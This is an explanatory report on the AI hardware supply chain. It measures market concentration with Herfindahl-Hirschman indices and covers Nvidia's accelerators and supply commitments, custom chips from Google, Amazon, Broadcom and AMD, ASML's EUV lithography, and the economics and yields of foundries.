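# The supply chain beneath AI: chips, factories, software, clouds and electricity

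## The layers of the AI supply chain and how concentration is measured

The AI supply chain consists of the inputs an artificial intelligence application depends on: the machines that print chips, the chips themselves, the software that programs them, the data centres that hold them and the electricity that runs them. People in the industry also call it the stack, and each kind of input a layer. Several layers have only a few suppliers, and one has a single supplier. These companies' prices, contracts and building plans help determine who can develop AI, and a government with authority over one of them can cut off its supplies to other countries.

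The AI supply chain supports both training, which makes a model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model each time somebody uses it. Both use compute, the computing capacity used for AI, which the industry measures in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or megawatts of electrical power. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Training one takes many thousands of chips that work in parallel and exchange data continuously.

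### One request, followed down the chain

When someone asks a chatbot to explain a clause in a rental contract, the question goes first to an application, the product the user sees. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples, and many smaller companies sell applications for law, medicine or programming that rely on a model someone else trained.

The application sends the text to a model, which computes the answer piece by piece. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the leading American models. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot compete by releasing models that anyone can download and run.

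The model usually runs in a cloud, a service that rents out computers over a network. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest cloud providers. The hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on a very large scale, are these three and Meta, which builds mostly for its own use. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

Cloud services run in data centres, which are buildings full of servers, network cables and cooling equipment. Cloud companies own many of these buildings and lease others. Some AI developers have begun to build their own.

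The servers contain accelerators, which are chips built for the many simultaneous calculations that AI requires. Nvidia designs most accelerators, AMD is its closest direct rival, and Google and Amazon design custom chips mainly for their own data centres.

An accelerator would be idle much of the time without memory fast enough to supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips beside the processor, and three companies supply it: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Advanced packaging joins the memory and processor on one base, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of it.

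TSMC is also the leading foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Samsung and Intel are the other two with comparable ambitions. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* puts TSMC's share of contracts for the most advanced chips in 2024 at about 90%. Before a foundry can make a chip, engineers have to lay it out with specialised design software. Cadence and Synopsys are among the leading suppliers of this software.

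A foundry needs a lithography machine that uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. The OECD notes that the two other large lithography firms, Nikon and Canon of Japan, never brought an EUV machine into operation.

Electricity enters the supply chain at the data centre. There are many power companies, most of them regional, so a builder has less trouble finding a seller than getting a large new connection in a reasonable time.

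Other papers divide the chain differently. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) has five layers: compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) has eight, adding raw materials, telecommunications networks and devices such as phones and robots. A finer division of the hardware makes sense in this report because a single "compute" layer would hide the difference between a market with three suppliers and a market with one.

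Frost and colleagues find that Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are active in most or all of the five layers in their study, while TSMC, ASML and SK hynix mostly stick to their specialities. The large American firms worked in two layers on average in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. Measuring concentration one layer at a time therefore counts Google separately as a model developer, a cloud company and a chip designer, and leaves out any advantage it gains from being all three.

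A chokepoint is a layer with so few suppliers that one firm or government can hold up everything above it. *AI Supply Chains* (Cen, 2025) treats chokepoints, where one failure cascades through the system, and market concentration, where power accumulates, as separate concerns. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), uses an input's share of a product's cost to judge how a chokepoint would do harm. When the input's price rises, the product's cost rises in proportion to that share. Akimitsu cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers account for about 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, so a 10% rise in server prices adds about 6% to that cost. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, accounts for almost none of a chip's cost, so its price could multiply with little effect on the chip's buyer, but a manufacturer that needs gallium cannot make the chip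 without it.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists and competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Since 2023 the American antitrust agencies have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

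Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put Amazon at 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%. The squares of these shares are 841, 400 and 169. They sum to 1,410, about what seven equal firms would give. Akimitsu reports the same number for the cloud, which shows that the figure dates from the third quarter of 2025 and covers only these three companies.

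Leaving out the smaller companies changes the total little, because small shares add little when squared. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) used Synergy's newer data to report that, a year later, Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. The squares of these shares sum to 1,293. Adding the other eighteen companies on Synergy's list, from Alibaba and Oracle at 4% each down to a dozen at around 1%, raises the total only to about 1,360.

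For accelerators, Akimitsu has no index, only an analyst estimate that one firm supplies about 86% of the market. That is enough to calculate a narrow range for the index. The leader alone contributes 86², or 7,396. The other 14% adds almost nothing if countless tiny firms divide it, and 14², or 196, if a single rival holds all of it. At that share, the index must therefore lie between 7,396 and 7,592. The range is much wider when the leader is smaller. From Amazon's 26% alone, one could conclude only that the cloud index lies between 676 and 2,512.

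The table gives Akimitsu's figures and adds the accelerator range. The paper appeared in August 2026 and gives its values as of July 2026, but most of the shares are for 2025.

| Layer or step | Leading share | HHI | Year described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19%, one firm | about 1,150 | July 2026 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63%, three firms | 1,410 | 2025 |
| Chip-design software | 74%, three firms | 2,030 | 2025 |
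| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, one firm | 4,174 | 2025 |
| AI accelerators | 86%, one firm | 7,396 to 7,592 (calculated here) | 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 | 2025 |
| EUV lithography | 100%, ASML | about 10,000 | 2025 |
| Chipmaking equipment | 70%, five firms | not available | 2025 |
| Silicon wafers | 90%, five firms | not available | 2025 |
| Leading-edge chip manufacturing | 92%, Taiwan | not available | 2025, from a 2021 source |
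| Cobalt refining | 79%, China | 6,241 | 2024 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90%, China | 8,100 | 2024 |
| Graphite processing | 93%, China | 8,649 | 2024 |
| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 | 2025 |

Akimitsu interprets the numbers as a gradient from modest concentration among models and clouds, where regulators focus most of their attention, to severe concentration among the physical inputs. The paper then asks which of those inputs industrial policy could rebuild elsewhere. The gradient broadly holds for the firm-level rows, which rise from about 1,150 to 10,000. The bottom four rows aren't comparable with these because they measure concentration by country, and a country can contain many competing firms.

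The top row also shows fragmentation only among developers who buy models. Its data come from OpenRouter, a platform through which developers send requests to many different models, and whose customers shop around. The market for consumer chatbots was much less fragmented in 2024. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, cite a 60% share for ChatGPT that year, which by itself would have given that market a concentration score of 3,600 or higher.

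How a market is defined matters just as much further down the supply chain. Akimitsu defends narrow definitions by arguing that buyers have few or no ready substitutes at each layer. That is plainly right for EUV machines but less clear for accelerators, because a custom chip from Google or Amazon can do some of the same work as an Nvidia chip. An estimate based only on chips sold to outside customers would also miss those that Google and Amazon build for themselves.

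Concentration figures for memory can date quickly. An index of 4,174 with a leader at 57% implies that the other two suppliers had about 22% and 21%. By the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), SK hynix had 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, which gives an index of about 3,900. Samsung may since have taken the lead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports a Bernstein estimate, based on export statistics, of $8.7 billion in third-quarter HBM sales for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Such a change of leader barely moves the index, which cannot fall below 3,333 in a market with three suppliers, so a layer can look almost closed while two companies compete hard for first place.

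### Four questions to ask of each layer

Two layers with the same index can leave a customer in very different positions. To tell them apart, a reader should ask four things of each layer:

- How fast can customers switch to another supplier?
- How long would a rival need to build?
- Do all the suppliers sit in one country?
- Has somebody already bought the capacity?

Cloud providers are harder to leave than a concentration index of 1,410 suggests. Gambacorta and Shreeti point to the fees providers charge for moving data out and to proprietary software that does not run elsewhere. They attribute much of Nvidia's hold on the accelerator market to CUDA, the software platform that comes with its chips and that developers have learned to program in. A developer on OpenRouter, by contrast, can send the next request to a different model. A concentration index can also overstate market power because,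 as Akimitsu concedes, a high share need not bring power over prices if new firms can enter easily or the buyer is itself powerful.

The time it takes to build new capacity varies even more between layers. Anthropic and SpaceX both entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX after buying the AI company xAI earlier in the year (Haranas). Evidently, a company with money and a supply of chips can build a large cloud business fairly quickly. Memory takes longer, with the main new factories expected to start production only in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on research by the firm Counterpoint. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, according to figures in Akimitsu. Only one company sells EUV machines,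 and nobody can say when a second will.

A market with several suppliers can still depend heavily on one country. SK hynix and Samsung are rivals, but both are South Korean, and together they had about 83% of HBM sales in the second quarter of 2026. The index for HBM is about 3,900 when counted by firm and about 7,200 when counted by country of headquarters. The gap is even wider for frontier models. Akimitsu's count for 2025, which uses a broad definition and covers 164 models, gives an index of around 490 by organisation. Chinese organisations released 48% of those models and American ones 41%, so the index by country is roughly 4,000. Having competing suppliers in one country protects a buyer if one firm has a bad year, but not if an export ban, an earthquake or a war affects them all.

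Even a layer with several suppliers in several countries can sell out. DRAM, the ordinary computer memory from which manufacturers also build HBM stacks, had four sizeable producers in the third quarter of 2026, with 38%, 29%, 21% and 9% of revenue. That gives a concentration index of about 2,800, well below the figure for HBM. By the Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网, worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier while the quantity shipped grew by only about 4%, so almost all of the increase came from higher prices. A Counterpoint analyst said customers who had once haggled over price were competing to secure supply. The largest buyers had moved early. 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, cites the research firm TrendForce as reporting that North American cloud companies finished negotiating supply contracts lasting several years and then ordered more on top. Price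 ceilings in such contracts cover about half of all DRAM purchases, and a newcomer without a contract has to bid for memory at the uncapped price.

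## AI accelerators: who designs them and who gets them

Accelerators are the most concentrated of the layers that AI developers and cloud companies buy from directly. Nvidia leads the market partly because its chips are fast. A modern AI system also needs memory, switches and cooling designed to work with the chips, and Nvidia now sells all of these together.

### Arithmetic, memory and links

Matrix multiplication dominates AI computing, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*. Each layer of a neural network holds a grid of numbers called weights. The chip computes each output by multiplying the layer's inputs by one row of weights and adding the products. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs needs 100 million multiplications, but none of the 10,000 sums depends on any other, so a chip can work on all of them at once. An ordinary processor has a few dozen powerful cores that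 handle varied instructions in sequence, while an accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units that do the same operation side by side.

Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), which first did this kind of work for video games. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium use a narrower design called a systolic array, a grid of multipliers in which each unit passes its result directly to its neighbour. Peake recalls that Google's first TPU ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor and 80 times the energy efficiency. Designers have since made chips faster by using less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little more to gain from this method.

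An AI chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies the numbers. A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second by Nvidia's specifications, so it takes about 21 milliseconds to read the weights of a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. The arithmetic for one token is about 140 billion operations, which takes 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate of nearly 2,000 trillion a second. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

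Operators reduce this waste by answering many requests at once, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them. On the figures above, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 300 simultaneous requests. But the chip also has to read each conversation's stored context separately, so in practice memory speed matters even with many users.

The largest models do not fit on one chip. Engineers split each layer across several accelerators, which calculate their parts and exchange the results before the next layer can start. In training, thousands of accelerators work on different examples and then combine their corrections to the weights, so a slow link anywhere delays them all.

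Nvidia's NVLink connects GPUs within a server or rack. Between racks, data centres use either InfiniBand, a specialised network technology that Nvidia has dominated since it bought Mellanox in 2020, or Ethernet, an open standard with several suppliers. The chip company Broadcom is Nvidia's strongest challenger in networking. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chip entered volume production in March 2026 as the first Ethernet chip to carry 102.4 terabits a second. It forecast that Nvidia's competing product would not be available in volume before the second half of the year. Broadcom is also trying to bring Ethernet inside the rack, where NVLink is strongest. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that customers have begun to install its Tomahawk Ultra chip, and that Broadcom expects them to use it within racks in its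 2027 financial year.

Epoch AI now has an index that rates accelerators on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) used this index to estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Raw 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same period. Comparing chips by arithmetic alone would therefore have missed much of the recent improvement.

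### From chip to rack

Manufacturers traditionally mounted an AI chip on a circuit board, put several boards in a server and put several servers in a rack, a cabinet about the height of a person. Nvidia's current product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a complete rack containing 72 GPUs, 36 ordinary processors and the switches that connect them. All the GPUs can exchange data over NVLink, so software can treat the rack almost as one large accelerator.

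High-speed electrical signals travel only a short way along copper cable, so the chips have to sit close together. Chips packed this tightly need liquid cooling and a power supply designed around them. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) points out that a cloud company that once compared GPUs now also has to compare network bandwidth, memory capacity, power and cooling.

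A rival to Nvidia has to match a whole system that changes every year. Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and its successor, Feynman, in 2028. Kerravala (2026) argues in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the company's protection from competitors has always come from the systems, software and supply chain around its chips, not from the chips themselves. The latest launch supports this, since the hyperscalers had Vera Rubin racks in production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Nvidia's CUDA software is a separate reason customers stay loyal.

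### Nvidia's sales and its buyers

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, slightly more than double that of a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, or 93% of the total. The Vera Rubin platform contributed $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, excluding any sales to China.

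Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of what was sold, was 74.8%. Of every $100 a customer paid, about $25 covered chips, memory, assembly and other direct costs. Operating expenses, which include research, took another $8, leaving $67 in operating profit. These margins are unusually high for a manufacturer that buys its most important components from powerful suppliers, and they give Nvidia's customers a strong reason to design their own chips.

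The largest of those customers are the hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Everyone else, including neoclouds, AI developers, governments and all of China, owned the rest.

These ownership figures include the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, but they still set a minimum for the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia chips. Nvidia chips made up about 66% of world capacity at the time, and other designers' chips made up the remaining 34%. Even if the five companies had owned all of that 34%, they would have needed another 37 percentage points from Nvidia chips to reach 71%. They must therefore have held at least 56% of installed Nvidia capacity. The true share was probably higher, because Huawei's chips, for example, went mostly to Chinese customers.

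### Reserving the scarce parts

Nvidia designs its chips but buys the manufacturing, memory and packaging. In August 2026 its commitments to suppliers stood at $279 billion, mainly for long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, as 정 reported in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (2026). Memory accounted for $160 billion of commitments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Supply commitments reached $390 billion in the October quarter's results, up 40% in one quarter. Nvidia's commitments to its own customers bring the total to $540 billion.

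The direct cost of everything Nvidia sold in the October quarter was about $29 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would pay for more than three years of supplies. Nvidia will use it up sooner if sales keep growing, but Colette Kress, the finance chief, told analysts that the contracts run to the end of the decade (Kerravala).

A memory maker takes years to build a factory and risks finding no customers when it opens. A buyer that promises to take a fixed quantity removes much of this risk, and in return the maker sets aside part of its output. A rival buyer that arrives a year later may find the production lines booked, even if it has a better chip and enough money.

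Such reservations matter most for the parts in shortest supply. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor chips. A newcomer could probably have found a factory to make its processors that year, but very little memory to go with them. Packaging starts about eight weeks before the finished accelerator ships and can't begin without the memory, so even a short delay in memory supply holds up the whole accelerator.

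Some competitors can still secure supply despite Nvidia's contracts. Broadcom says it has secured enough to double its AI chip revenue to about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and to double it again in 2028 (CRN). But start-ups lack the multi-year orders from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that Broadcom can show its suppliers. Nvidia also takes a risk, because it must honour the contracts even if demand for AI computing falls.

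### The alternatives, and who can buy them

Until recently, Google used its TPUs itself and rented out time on them through its cloud, but did not sell the chips. In December 2025 Broadcom, which helps Google turn its designs into finished chips, named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order for TPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Broadcom plans to supply Anthropic with one gigawatt of TPUs, measured by power demand, in 2026 and another five gigawatts in 2027. It expects Anthropic to be its largest customer for custom chips by 2027 (CRN).

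Google trains Gemini on TPUs, which is the best evidence that a developer can train a frontier model without Nvidia. Anthropic has said it trains and runs Claude on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. Trainium is harder to get outside Amazon's cloud, where customers rent it by the hour. According to Peake, over a million Trainium chips run Claude.

AMD's Instinct is commercially the closest substitute for an Nvidia GPU, because any company can order it unless export rules forbid the sale. It has nonetheless had few customers. According to estimates that Epoch AI relies on, Meta and Microsoft bought most of the Instinct chips sold in 2024. OpenAI and Meta have since each committed to six gigawatts of Instinct GPUs. Those orders show that two frontier developers want a second supplier of GPUs, but not how much training they intend to do on AMD's chips.

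Broadcom's other large customers get chips that nobody else can buy. OpenAI's first, called Jalapeno, began shipping in Broadcom's quarter ending 2 August 2026, and OpenAI is due to install 1.3 gigawatts of it in 2027. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says it runs frontier models at half the cost of a GPU and outperforms Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation (CRN). Tan is selling the chip, and his comparisons are for inference on OpenAI's own models, the work Jalapeno was built for, so they are little guide to its performance in training. Three gigawatts of Meta's chip, MTIA, are planned by the end of 2028, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

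| Accelerator | Who can get it | Use in frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | Any buyer, within export rules; many clouds rent them out | The usual choice for developers without a custom chip |
| Google TPU | Google, its cloud customers and, as a direct buyer, Anthropic | Gemini; part of Claude's training |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon and its cloud customers | Part of Claude's training |
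| AMD Instinct | Any buyer, within export rules | Little public evidence, despite large orders |
| OpenAI Jalapeno | OpenAI | Little public evidence; designed around inference |
| Meta MTIA | Meta | Little public evidence |

Custom chips weaken Nvidia's hold on its largest customers but do little for smaller ones. Designing a chip only makes sense for a company that will use an enormous number of them. Six customers account for most of the growth in Broadcom's AI chip revenue, according to The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips*. A university or start-up can rent a TPU or Trainium chip, but if it wants to own accelerators, it usually has to choose between Nvidia and AMD.

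### Market shares and total capacity

Nvidia's share depends on what one counts. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, and that Nvidia accounted for roughly half of the chips but over 66% of the computing capacity. Google came second. Epoch AI includes the chips Google and Amazon make for themselves, which probably explains part of the difference from Akimitsu's figure of 86%. If Nvidia's share is 66%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for accelerators would be between 4,356 and 5,512 instead of above 7,000, but that is still far above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

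Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts different chips into H100-equivalents so that it can add them up. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for an H100, so one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3. The method leaves out memory and the links between chips, and it counts chips on delivery, which can be some time before anyone switches them on. Most of the estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable because the company discloses the most, and those for Trainium are the least reliable.

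The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year (Juniewicz and You, 2026, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). In 2023, when developers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new generation of chips.

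Those figures describe new capacity. Total installed capacity grew about 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li, so more than half of the world's AI computing power was less than a year old. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, cites an Epoch AI figure of about 12 million H100-equivalents for the largest sites, or roughly 27% of the capacity deployed worldwide. That implies a world total of around 44 million in July 2026.

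Google appears to be gaining ground. Somala and You (2026) estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equaled that of two million H100s, twice the total shipped the quarter before. By comparison, a market that doubles every nine months grows by about 26% a quarter. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, especially when a new TPU model has just gone on sale, but Broadcom's orders for 2027 also suggest that Google is gaining ground.

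### Who waits

Rapid growth has not ended the shortage. In late 2025, Nvidia told investors that cloud companies had sold out of its GPUs. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Broadcom also says that demand exceeds its sales forecast for 2027.

A seller with too few goods can raise the price until enough buyers give up, which is roughly what memory makers have done with DRAM. Nvidia has probably raised its prices less than the shortage would allow. Its gross margin was 75.0% in the July quarter and 74.8% in the October quarter, so its prices have risen about as fast as its costs. Customers willing to pay the current price still go without, and Nvidia has to decide which ones. This allocation gives the company an influence over AI development that market share doesn't measure.

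On an earnings call in February 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company tries to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to customers whose data centres are not ready. Avoiding such deliveries makes commercial sense, since an accelerator in a warehouse loses value every month. Tan told analysts that Broadcom could ship significantly more chips, but he worried about whether customers would be able to install them on time.

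The readiness test favors the hyperscalers, however. A company passes it if it already has land, a grid connection and a finished building, and the hyperscalers have more of these than anyone. Even if Nvidia applied the test consistently, most chips would go to them.

The first deliveries of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks offer some evidence of how it chooses between customers. By November 2026 the racks were running at Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius (Blackwood). This list is consistent with both favouritism and Huang's explanation, and only Nvidia's order book could settle the question. CoreWeave and Nebius, two neoclouds in which Nvidia has invested, are on the list, while Amazon, a far larger company that designs competing chips, is not. But Google, which designs the most successful competing chip, was also among the first to get the racks, and Amazon may have ordered later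 or been slower to prepare its buildings.

Waiting for accelerators puts AI developers at a disadvantage because the chips become outdated quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. A developer that receives its chips a year late loses about a quarter of that period, while competitors ahead of it in the queue are already ordering the next generation.

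## Making leading-edge chips: lithography machines and foundries

Outside China, nearly every company that designs a leading accelerator has TSMC manufacture it. TSMC prints the finest layers using machines that only ASML sells. The wait for accelerators therefore begins well before a customer orders from Nvidia, because the factories take years to build and equip. These factories use leading-edge nodes, the newest generations of chip manufacturing, which the industry labels 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. The labels are trade names and no longer match any dimension on the chip.

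### From design file to finished die

Engineers describe in code what a chip should do. Design software then turns the code into billions of transistors, places them, draws the wiring and checks that signals arrive on time. The software follows rules that the foundry sets for each manufacturing process, such as how close two wires may run. A design made for one foundry's process therefore needs months of rework before another foundry can make it, but moving it to the same foundry's next process can be easy. TSMC said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it had kept the rules for its A13 process, due in 2029, compatible with those for A14, due in 2028.

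A mask maker uses electron beams to write the pattern for each layer of a chip onto a plate called a mask. A leading-edge chip needs dozens of masks, and a full set costs tens of millions of dollars. If the finished chip has a design error, the company that designed it may have to pay for new masks and wait months for new chips.

The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, and coats it with a light-sensitive film called photoresist. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the wafer, one small field at a time. A chemical developer then washes away part of the film, leaving a stencil. Etching machines cut the pattern into the material underneath, and deposition machines add thin films of metal or insulator. The factory repeats this cycle for every layer, building the transistors first and then the wiring above them.

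Making a chip can involve more than 1,000 steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A wafer typically spends three months or more in the factory. Probes then test each die, the rectangle of silicon that will become one chip. A saw or laser cuts the dies apart, and the ones that pass go to packaging, where an accelerator also gets its memory.

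Besides lithography machines, a foundry needs other equipment and materials to finish a wafer. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron are the main suppliers of etching and deposition machines. Japanese companies, including Shin-Etsu, JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, are important suppliers of photoresist.

### How an EUV machine works

The finest detail that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

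R = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the rest of the process, and engineers struggle to get it much below 0.3. The previous generation of machines uses ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres, with water between the lens and the wafer to raise NA to 1.35. With k at 0.3, such a machine prints details of about 43 nanometres. With the same k, an EUV machine, which uses light of 13.5 nanometres and has an NA of 0.33, prints details of about 12 nanometres. Chipmakers can reach finer details on the older machines by splitting one layer into several exposures, but each extra exposure takes time and has to line up with the previous one.

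Ordinary lamps and lasers can't produce enough EUV light for a factory, so ASML's machine makes it by firing about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. According to *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026), EUV lithography became practical for mass production only in 2018, after these light sources began to deliver more than 125 watts reliably.

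Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mask is a mirror too. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and even a very good one reflects only about 70% of the light. If the light bounces eleven times between the source and the wafer, only about 2% of it (0.7¹¹) arrives. Designs with fewer mirrors would waste less light. The same paper discusses an estimate that one such design could cut the electricity needed to generate the light from a megawatt to about 80 kilowatts, but these designs are still far from being working production machines.

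An EUV machine costs more than €300 million, compared with about €50 million for the older type. Nikon and Canon, which already knew lithography well, also tried to develop the technology. The main obstacle for competitors is the number of difficult parts that have to work together. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 counts 5,100 suppliers. Trumpf, a German company, makes the lasers, and ASML bought the light-source maker Cymer in 2013. Carl Zeiss SMT, also German, is the only supplier of the optics. ASML's annual report, as quoted by longform.social, warns that the company would be "materially unable to conduct its business" if Zeiss could not keep up production.

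A competitor to ASML would need partners with equivalent skills and chipmakers willing to test its early machines on real wafers. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, twelve years before mass production. Even the improved version, High NA, which raises the numerical aperture to 0.55 and brings the finest detail down to about 7 nanometres, took almost ten years to develop. Customers had run more than 400,000 wafers through High NA machines by the end of 2025, but TSMC doesn't plan to adopt them until 2030. A newcomer would also have to catch up with machines that keep improving. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, and its current standard model handles 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous one.

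ASML is the only complete monopoly in the supply chain, but its gross margin was 57.5% in the third quarter of 2026, below TSMC's 66.4% and well below Nvidia's. Only a handful of companies buy EUV machines, and ASML needs their cooperation to develop the next one, which probably restrains its prices. ASML influences AI more through how many machines it builds and who gets them first than through its prices.

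In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company's planned supply of lithography machines would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML had already planned to raise capacity for standard EUV machines and the most advanced older ones by 30% in 2027, and had been considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to 69% above the 2026 level. Some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML is looking for ways to expand further, and it also sells upgrades that let machines already in factories process more wafers.

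### Why so few foundries remain

A foundry pays most of its costs before it sells a chip. Suppose a plant costs $20 billion, the owner writes it off over five years, and it can process 50,000 wafers a month. Each wafer has to cover about $6,700 of the construction cost if the plant runs full, or about $13,300 if it runs half empty. The company with the most orders can therefore charge less than a smaller competitor and still earn more to spend on the next generation of plants.

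Yield, the share of dies that work, adds to the leader's advantage. The simplest formula for it is

Y = exp(−D × A)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. A die has D × A defects on average. If they fall at random, the formula gives the chance that a die has none. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of 1 cm² yields exp(−0.1), or about 90%. An accelerator die of 8 cm², close to the largest that a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure, yields exp(−0.8), or about 45%.

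The table uses illustrative defect rates, since foundries keep the real ones confidential. It assumes that about 65 accelerator dies fit on a wafer.

| Defects per cm² | Phone chip, 1 cm² | Accelerator die, 8 cm² | Good accelerator dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 44 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 29 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% | 6 |

A foundry with 0.3 defects per square centimetre instead of 0.1 would spend about 22% more on each good phone chip but five times as much on each good accelerator die. A second-rate process can therefore be good enough for phone chips but far too expensive for large AI chips. These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because defects tend to cluster and designers include spare circuits, so chipmakers can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest of the chip.

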